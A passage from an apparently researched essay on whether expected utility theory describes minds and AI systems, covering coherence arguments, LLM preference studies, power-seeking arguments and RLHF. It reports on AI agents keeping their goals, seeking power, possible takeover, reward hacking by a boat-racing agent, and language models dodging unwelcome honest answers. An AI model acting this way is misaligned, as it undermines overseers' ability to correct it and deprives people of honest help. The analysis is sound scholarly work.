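Limits on what counts as an outcome are claims about what minds care about, and they can be false. Someone who wants to climb a mountain doesn't want a helicopter to drop them at the top. Someone who keeps a promise cares about what they said last week. The axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome, so a theorist who counts only final states is adding their own interpretation.

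### Does coherence still push minds towards goals?

Grace accepts Shah's construction but thinks people conclude too much from it. Coherence might rule out no behaviour yet make some behaviours much more likely. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences, not on those an observer could invent for it. If a twitching creature can notice and change its conflicting preferences, it probably will, and it will then behave differently, even though an observer could have found a utility function that the twitching maximised.

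Her more realistic example is an assistant bot that buys someone a gym membership. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to get morning classes, and then accepts evening-only access for $1 off. It now pays $6 for something worse than it could have had for $5. We could say that the bot just likes agreeing to things. But if it actually has preferences for gym access and for money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, and both the bot and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

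Grace uses two parked cars, with a couple in each, to illustrate how a preference can be separate from behaviour. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and neither person will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off eventually.

She expects that agents which resolve conflicts between their preferences will usually become more goal-directed. If a creature hasn't settled whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls, fifteen, or something in between, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. It will then also waste fewer balls and so get more of what it wants.

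AI Impacts lists conditions that must hold for the pressure to become coherent to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. It must also stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority, and it must take the possible loss as a reason to become coherent instead of, say, concluding that losing money is good. People evidently don't meet these conditions very well, since they still give incoherent answers to Allais's gambles. Grace herself says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that it may not apply at all to a system without anything like preferences.

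Even strong pressure toward coherence would work only on what the agent already cares about. Grace grants that a creature valuing a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is perfectly coherent and has no reason of its own to change. An agent that cares about never lying would become more coherent by sticking to that rule, not by starting to pursue some result. Shah replied that the argument works if you assume an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumes goal-directedness from the start. I think he is right.

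Training could give an AI the missing goals, because reinforcement learning that scores results penalises going round in circles, even if doing so maximises some strange utility function. But this argument is about how developers train AI, and the coherence theorems add little to it.

### Can choices reveal beliefs and desires?

Grace's argument depends on a realist reading of the model, in which the utility function describes something in the agent's mind (Okasha's mentalistic interpretation). It is not enough that the agent acts as if it were maximizing utility. In reinforcement learning, some algorithms estimate how much reward each action will bring and pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust how likely the agent is to take each action and needn't store any estimates. Two trained agents might therefore act identically, and fit the same as-if representation, although only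 one compares values.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's or Savage's, don't tell us what is in an agent's mind. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never gets tired, even though it isn't human.

They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires. His preferences, which here mean his dispositions to choose, stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, and believes he knows how, but he still acts to keep her safe. Because his choices haven't changed, the theorem will wrongly assign him the same beliefs and desires as before.

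Meacham and Weisberg argue that the evidence suggests people's choices don't reflect their beliefs and desires in the way the theorem supposes. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Expected utility isn't the best available approximation either, since other theories that are just as abstract predict people's choices better.

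We could instead define a person's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. But then people whose choices break the axioms have no utilities, and everyone else maximises expected utility automatically. Telling either group that they ought to maximise it would be pointless.

Even the choices of a perfectly coherent agent fit more than one account of its beliefs. Zynda (2022), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, an article that first appeared in 2000, shows that they also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In his example, beliefs run from 1 to 10, so a probability *p* becomes 9*p* + 1. Take the walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. On this scale, the walker believes in rain to degree 6.4 and in dry weather to degree 4.6. Now suppose the walker decides by subtracting 1 from each belief before multiplying it by the utility:

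Take the umbrella: 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45

Leave it: 5.4 × 0 + 3.6 × 10 = 36

These are nine times the usual scores of 5 and 4, so the walker takes the umbrella either way. A realist who says that multiplying the scores only changes the units, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, has to explain when two representations describe different minds and when they are two notations for the same one. Edward Elliott tries to do this in a draft, *Realism and representations in decision theory*.

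Realists don't have to derive beliefs and desires from preferences. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Kenny Easwaran defends a version of decision theory that starts with probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat these as refinements of ordinary ideas like confidence and desire, and to let psychologists find out whether minds contain anything of the sort.

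Experiments can help, because they show what an agent does when its surroundings change. Levine gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would need some model of cause and effect. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible across a large enough range of changes to its environment, one can work out an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices.

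Suppose an agent wants to cure a patient. Treatment B cures 40% of patients, and treatment A works only on patients with a certain gene. We vary the chance that the patient has the gene and find the point at which the agent switches from B to A. If it switches at 50%, it is acting as if A cures 80% of patients with the gene, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it switches at 80%, it is acting as if A cures 50% of them.

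This method requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. As Levine points out, if we know neither the agent's goal nor its model of the world, many pairs of goal and model will fit the same behaviour. The theorem also doesn't show how the agent stores its model, or whether it stores one at all.

### When thinking has a cost

No real mind has the unlimited computing power that a perfect maximiser would need. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding procedure, which he called satisficing. The agent decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. It raises its standard if good options are easy to find and lowers it if they are hard to find.

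Satisficing can maximise expected utility. Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Each flat is equally likely to give them any utility from 0 to 100, and each viewing reduces their utility by 2. If they take the first flat worth at least 80, they will view five on average, losing 10, and get a flat worth 90 on average, for a net utility of 80. If they hold out for a flat worth at least 95, they will view twenty on average, losing 40, and get a flat worth 97.5 on average, for a net utility of 57.5. The best standard they could set is 80.

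But to work out that 80 is best, they would have to know how good the available flats are likely to be. Simon's satisficer doesn't need to know this, because their standard comes from experience. The two procedures can therefore lead to the same flat through different reasoning.

Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have extended the idea of weighing the costs of thought into a theory called resource rationality. It predicts that, of the strategies a mind is able to run, it will use the one with the highest value of

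expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

This can make some apparent mistakes look sensible. People estimating an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little, which is called anchoring. If each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before, it makes sense to stop early. Finding the best way to make a decision can be harder than making the decision, but the mind needn't calculate that stopping early is the best strategy, since evolution or practice may have found it.

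Resource rationality has its own version of the twitching problem. If a theorist can assume anything about how much time and effort thinking takes, any behaviour will count as the best use of limited resources. The theory only makes predictions if those assumptions come from independent evidence, such as measurements of how long people take.

Limited computation affects beliefs as well as choices. Standard probability theory requires a rational agent to be certain of every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. Levine describes a weaker standard called logical induction, in which a reasoner prices mathematical statements like shares and updates the prices as proofs come in. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader that runs reasonably fast and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit. This test resembles the money pump but limits the exploiter's computing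 power.

Real minds have limited computation, so they cannot work out the expected utility of every possible plan. This rules out the expected utility model as a literal description of how minds choose plans, but only limits its other uses.

### A reasoner inside the world it models

The purest form of the rational agent is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It gives a program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2^(−*n*), so each extra bit halves the weight, and it ignores programs that contradict its observations so far. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so no computer could run it.

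AIXI would be a strange model of a mind even if we had that much computing power. It receives observations and rewards from the world and sends actions back, but its thinking happens outside that world. It models every possible world as a computer program, and no program can compute AIXI, so it never considers a world that contains itself. It could learn that falling anvils crush things, but it couldn't accurately represent an anvil crushing the machine it runs on.

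In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast this kind of agent with one that is part of its world. They use the examples of Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, and Emmy, who lives inside her world. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can damage her and she can alter herself. She also has trouble working out what would happen if she did something she isn't going to do.

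The last problem can ruin even a very easy choice. A program can take either a $5 or a $10 bill. It looks for proofs about what it will get for each action, then takes the action with the better proven result. If it found a proof that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it nothing, it would take the $5. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. The statement "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" would then be true, because the program doesn't take the $10. The program can therefore verify that what the proof says would be true if it were provable. Levine explains a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that when a formal system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement. So the program can find the proof and may take the $5.

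Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Levine applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player is a copy of a program called FairBot, which can read its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies that the two copies cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever, and no opponent can exploit them by defecting. The usual argument for defecting assumes that the other player's move stays fixed when you change yours. That assumption fails here because the other player's move depends on what it can prove about yours.

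These problems limit the model without refuting it. The axioms start from a list of options and what each may lead to. They don't require the agent to be outside the world, but for an agent like Emmy it is hard to say what belongs on the list. Demski and Garrabrant still want a theory of rational agency, one that covers agents like her. The model's trouble with such agents matters for alignment because an advanced AI system would be a physical part of its world and might well be able to read and change its own code.

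### Skill, bodies and breakdowns

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI researchers' idea that thinking means applying rules to a stock of facts. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that beginners follow rules but experts mostly don't. A good driver, for example, sees that it is time to slow down and does so without comparing options. Dreyfus thought people can tell what matters in a situation because they have bodies and needs and grew up in a shared way of life, and he didn't think anyone could write all this down as more facts.

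Terry Winograd, who had written a famous early language program, came to a similar view. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores describe someone chairing a heated meeting. The chair can't pause to work out the consequences of each remark, and saying nothing is also an action. On their account, people usually stop to reflect when something breaks down, and even then they have to decide what the problem is. A commuter whose old car keeps failing might see the problem as a choice between two garages, between repairing the car and buying a new one, or between driving and taking the bus. Someone has to come up with the options before expected utility theory can be used to compare them.

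Dreyfus's forecast about machines has held up poorly. Levine reports that, as of May 2026, AI systems with no human body or upbringing could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. This success is weaker evidence against his view of skill, because developers didn't write these systems' abilities as explicit rules.

Dreyfus, Winograd and Flores want to know how people come to see a situation as having certain options and stakes. Expected utility theory is about which option to choose after that, so their argument mostly doesn't address the theory. Savage himself thought it would be ridiculous to plan a picnic or play chess by considering every possible course of action, and meant his theory for "small worlds" that leave most things out. The argument is a problem for a realist who thinks that all intelligent action comes from comparing options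 in the head, but not for as-if representations, because the good driver's choices may still fit a utility function.

### Goals as predictions

Some neuroscientists replace the utility maximiser with an agent that tries to make its predictions come true. In Levine's comparison, both agents have a model of how the world works and update their beliefs as observations come in.

| | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
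|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Updates them exactly, by the rules of probability | Picks the closest match among beliefs simple enough for it to hold |
| Goal | A utility for each possible course of events | A probability for each observation, higher for those it would like to have |
| Choice | Maximises expected utility | Minimises expected surprise, minus the information it expects to gain |

The surprise of an observation is −log *g*, where *g* is the probability that the agent's goal gives it. Suppose a creature's goal gives a probability of 0.99 to being warm, with a body temperature of 37°C, and 0.01 to being cold. In base-10 logarithms, being cold has a surprise of 2 and being warm has almost none. If the creature has a 50% chance of being cold without a coat and a 10% chance with one, its expected surprise is about 1.0 without the coat and 0.2 with it, so it puts on the coat.

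So far, this is equivalent to maximising expected utility. If we define the utility of an observation as log *g*, the creature maximises expected utility by putting on the coat. Levine notes that we can translate any bounded utility function over observations into a goal of this kind.

The two views differ on the value of information. A utility maximiser wants information only if it might lead to a better choice later. An active predictor values information directly, which takes less computation than planning far ahead and can stand in for it. Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to be heads or tails, and nothing depends on which it is. If the predictor's goal is neutral about what it sees there, looking under the cup is worth log 2, or about 0.3. It would accept a 15-percentage-point increase in its chance of being cold just to look. A utility maximiser that cared only about warmth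 wouldn't accept any extra risk.

The value of information also gives the units a meaning that they lack in ordinary utility theory, where doubling all of a maximiser's utilities doesn't change its choices. If we double an active predictor's surprises but not the value it puts on information, it will care more about being warm and less about finding things out.

In this view, an agent measures surprise against its goal and also wants information, so a dark, quiet room may score badly on both counts. An older objection is that an agent which wants to avoid surprise should sit in such a room, because it can predict everything there. That would follow if the agent measured surprise against what it expects to happen.

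The active predictor is a better starting point for describing minds with limited computing power, because it builds those limits into the agent's beliefs. But Shah's problem still applies. In a predictable world, the twitching robot will look purposeful if we give it a goal that assigns all its probability to whatever the robot is about to observe. If a creature gives something up to look under the cup, a defender of utility maximisation can always add "knowing how the coin landed" to the things it wants.

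## Do today's AI systems fit the model, and do warnings of danger depend on it?

The coherence argument does not show that advanced AI systems must act as if they maximised expected utility, but they might anyway. Researchers have started to test this on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that a utility function fits these models' choices well, and that the fit is better for more capable models.

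### Asking a chatbot what it prefers

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because models often favour one letter.

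Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. Mazeika and colleagues chose the averages and variances that best fitted some of the answers, then used them to predict the rest.

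These predictions were more accurate for more capable models, and circular preferences were rarer. A model that chose at random between the options in each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did in less than 1%. When the options included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, larger models valued them closer to their expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

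This could still be an as-if representation. But Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple statistical tools, called linear probes, to estimate utilities from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So these models contain information about how they will rank outcomes, though the probes can't show that the models use it when they choose.

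### What forced choice hides

The study's most disturbing result was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would by one measure trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. For each of several countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the model's utility for *N* lives there. They then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country were worth one life in another.

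In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate its preferences between lives in the same countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair when that was the midpoint of a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues averaged these ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they didn't test the ten-to-one figure directly. Still, a ranking that disappears when the model can answer "No preference" is weak evidence that it cares more about some nationalities. However, GPT-4o may have learned to give the fair-sounding answer whenever there is one. To find out, researchers would need to observe choices in which staying neutral has a downside.

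Forced choice is an even worse test of completeness, because a model that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot leave a pair unranked. Mazeika and colleagues nonetheless treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever option was listed first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by picking "A" in both orders. Counting such answers as 50–50 also made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

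A preferential gap would produce the same answers, and $10,000 is too large an improvement on $3,000 to rule out such a gap. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose even $3,001 over the car.

The statistics can hide a gap too. Suppose a model always takes $4,000 over $3,000, but has a gap between the car and either sum. We can give the two sums average utilities of 0.5 and 0, each with a variance of 0.01, and give the car an average of 0.25 with a variance of 4. The formula then predicts:

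| Choice | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|
| $4,000 over $3,000 | More than 99.9% |
| Car over $3,000 | 55% |
| Car over $4,000 | 45% |

We would expect roughly these choices from a model with a gap in its preferences, and the formula represents that gap as a very variable opinion of the car. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a model's preferences are complete.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a more promising design. It arranges seven versions of an outcome on a ladder and compares each version 20 times with each of 30 statements from outside the ladder. If a model reliably prefers higher rungs to lower ones, but chooses about evenly between each of several rungs and the same outside statement, its preferences may have a gap. Researchers could also offer "No preference" as an answer, then slightly improve one option and see whether the model still gives that answer.

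### Do the preferences survive a change of setting?

Khan and colleagues found that small changes in format can alter a model's answers. They gave five models 180 survey questions about values, sometimes listing the answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries. They also had models compare versions of job applicants' cover letters, and found that asking for reasons before a rating could change the rating considerably.

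By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typos or put long passages of code before them. The choice of options may explain the difference. A list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid strike has many easy comparisons, which keep the overall ranking stable even if the answers to close comparisons change. Survey questions about values probably involve more close comparisons.

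Both studies rely mostly on what models say they would prefer or how they would rate something. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead made models work on the tasks they chose. It tested 20 models, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose between long and short versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between professional tasks from 44 occupations. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. They also favored abstract questions similar to the subjects they write about when free to choose.

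More capable models had fewer circular preferences between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured the option in one position, such as "A", the correlation weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks, it was only −0.25 after the same exclusion, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because they consider choices that depend on position incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues treat such choices as a sign of indifference, which is coherent. How coherent a model looks therefore depends partly on how researchers interpret these choices.

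Preferring one task to another also differs from having a goal. A model may prefer writing metaphors to converting Roman numerals without caring how many metaphors exist. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted the models' other choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. But according to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use the models' preferences to improve their performance. An agent that cared about those outcomes should try harder to bring them about if it believed its effort would help.

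Models also have trouble keeping numerical judgements consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' estimates of how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the vase for the lamp. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. These were estimates of someone else's preferences, so they are better evidence of how well a model can serve people than of what it would pursue itself.

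### Wrong goals or random errors?

Even a model that ranks outcomes consistently might act erratically over a long task. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues investigated whether models' mistakes look more like steady pursuit of the wrong goal or like noise. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers twice:

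| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues adapted this measure to each type of task, including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much less consistent, though about as accurate. Within one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

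Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. But error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If a larger model reduces bias² from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its total error falls from 8 to 3, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. Hägele and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest value of a function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance.

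Variance is also easier to reduce than bias in some settings. Averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* but doesn't change the bias. An agent that has already sent an email can't average it with other attempts, but it can often check its work and correct mistakes. The leading models in these experiments date from 2025, and newer systems can finish much longer tasks, which would be hard if their errors accumulated without correction.

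The tasks had fairly clear right answers, so there was little risk of training a model towards the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers specify the wrong target, bias would increasingly dominate as models improve. Their results therefore offer little reassurance to anyone who worries mainly about a badly chosen reward.

### Would an agent with random goals seek power?

The best-known argument that AI systems would seek power comes from Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lays out how the argument leads from there to catastrophe. In outline:

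1. Staying in operation, keeping one's goals and gaining resources help an agent achieve almost any goal.
2. Capable agents will therefore tend to pursue these things.
3. Developers can't be confident that they have trained this tendency out of a system before they release it.
4. A system much more capable than people that sought power could be catastrophic for humanity.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to the move from 1 to 2. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. To find out what follows from rationality alone, he imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. If it has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. In decisions with more options or more steps, he finds three biases.

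The agent tends to leave less to chance. An option's expected utility is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages of random numbers vary less than the numbers do. If the outcomes' utilities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an option's expected utility has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ*p*²), where the *p*s are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is σ for an option with a certain outcome and about 0.71σ for a fair coin toss between two outcomes. Options with more certain outcomes are therefore more likely to rank either best or worst.

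It also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will choose *a* if it changes them, but can choose whichever of *a* and *b* it currently likes more if it keeps them. Keeping them gives it the better of two random utilities, and changing them gives it a third random utility. If all three come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

For a similar reason, the agent tends to keep its options open. If it can take one of five prizes, offered one per day, it will take the first only if it likes that prize best, which has a probability of one in five.

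Gallow argues that these biases don't amount to a general drive for survival or resources. Suppose the agent can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Playing offers more possible choices later, so the bias towards keeping options open favours playing. Becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, since the agent can't predict what it would then decide to do.

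Tarsney finds more truth in the argument. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an expected utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's range is wider in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. On this account, survival is usually worth having, because an agent that is still running can choose to do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

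Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they count outcomes differently. Tarsney's argument requires that shutting down can lead to the same outcomes as staying on but doing nothing. Gallow allows the agent to care about which choice it made, so the two choices never lead to the same outcome. The axioms are compatible with either approach.

Tarsney also proves that power can't always predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. If outcomes the agent likes are worth 1 and the others 0, the most it can expect is:

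| Agent | Position X | Position Y |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers X, and one that is hard to please prefers Y. Without knowing which kind is more common, we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

This problem mostly goes away if the agent could gain near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty suits almost every goal. The argument is therefore stronger for a system with a real chance of taking over than for one with many powerful rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

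### What expected utility adds to the argument

Tarsney and Gallow both assume that the agent maximises expected utility, although Tarsney doubts the coherence argument for this assumption. Much of the argument for danger works without it. An agent that violates the independence axiom in Allais's gambles can still see that money and computing power would help it.

Some of the conclusions depend on particular axioms. Tarsney shows that an expected utility maximiser will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position whose range is wider in every direction. This result relies on continuity, because an agent that gave absolute priority to avoiding the bad outcome would refuse any such risk. Predictions about shutdown can depend on completeness. Thornley's proposed agents have gaps in their preferences, so they don't prefer a longer life, but they could still want resources to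 use before they shut down. Engineers may be able to prevent some dangerous behaviour by designing agents that break particular axioms, but an agent that happens to break some other axiom may be no safer.

The assumption of random goals needs at least as much scrutiny. Training shapes what models prefer, and Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. These models were also less favourable to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which we would not expect if goals were random. However, they gave lower rankings than smaller models did to futures in which their own values changed significantly, which fits the bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes, and the limits of forced choice apply here too.

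### Harm without a utility function

An AI system can pursue a harmful goal even if its other preferences are inconsistent. It only has to recognise which steps would help and be able to take them. Similarly, a person with inconsistent preferences about Allais's gambles can still plan a burglary. The boat-racing agent that went round in circles for points pursued the wrong goal very effectively, and it had no preferences about anything outside the game.

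Wang and colleagues found a milder example in language models. All 20 models, including those whose preferences were most often circular, tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. This avoidance could deprive people of advice they need, and a model can show it without ranking everything else consistently.

Inconsistency from one attempt to the next is only a partial safeguard. If an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 1% of its attempts, a company that runs it a thousand times should expect about ten harmful shortcuts. Random errors are more likely to ruin a plan that takes months and has to survive many setbacks, so they matter more to forecasts of an AI takeover than to forecasts of harm that takes only a few steps.

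## What does the model assume about the people whose values an AI learns?

Researchers who make a chatbot choose between two options can mistake a gap in its preferences for a preference. Developers run a similar risk when they train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. To infer people's values from those choices, developers need a theory of how people choose, and they usually assume that people maximise expected utility, with some random error.

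### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. If a driver always slows down near a school, an algorithm might infer that the driver puts a high value on children's safety or on avoiding fines. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every such algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to their actions. This assumption matters much more for finding out what the driver wants than for copying the driver, because a wrong reward function may still produce good driving.

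People can't demonstrate tasks they can't perform, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one, but they can often still recognise good behaviour. RLHF makes use of this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the clip that showed better behaviour. A neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices by scoring the behaviour in each clip. Meanwhile, the agent learned to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly, which produced new clips to compare. Chatbot developers use pairs of written answers instead of clips.

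Both methods usually assume Boltzmann rationality. If *U*(A) is the expected utility of option A, the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(β*U*(A)) / (exp(β*U*(A)) + exp(β*U*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*U*(A) − *U*(B)))),

where β measures how reliable the person is. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the better option. RLHF typically uses this formula with β fixed at 1, under the name of the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

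The formula isn't part of the four axioms. Practitioners add it to explain how people could sometimes choose the option they like less.

### Three explanations for the same choices

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Reliability (β) | *U*(A) − *U*(B) | β × difference | Predicted choices of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
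| −1 | −1 | 1 | 73% |

In the first two rows, the person prefers A, and the only question is by how much. Since utility has no fixed unit, the answer usually makes no difference to what an AI should do for that person. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ambiguity is in some ways superficial. The ambiguity does matter if the person's reliability varies. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time when rested, and C over D 73% of the time when exhausted, they probably care more about the second choice, but the percentages don't show how much more.

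In the third row, the person likes B better but tends to choose what they like less. An AI that accepted this explanation would give them B whenever it could. Watching more choices won't rule the explanation out, because reversing the signs of β and all the person's utilities leaves every prediction the same. Amin and Singh show that an algorithm can remove the ambiguity that comes from seeing someone in too few situations by choosing new situations to observe, but they assume that the person behaves optimally.

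*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. It proves that any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. So once we allow for mistakes, the twitching robot's behaviour fits every utility function, not only the one specially made for it.

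Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the simplest explanations include some absurd ones:

| Planner | Reward function | What an AI would do with this reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
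| Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, including their mistakes |
| Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person does |

Each of these programs needs only a description of the person's behaviour and a few extra lines. The true explanation can't be much shorter, because it also has to produce that behaviour. It is probably longer, because it has to include the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the true explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity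 can't rule out that people want the opposite of what they seem to want.

The argument that the true explanation is longer is informal. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods work well on many well-specified problems, but they argue that an algorithm needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn all of these from behaviour. People evidently share many such assumptions, because they often agree that someone has acted irrationally.

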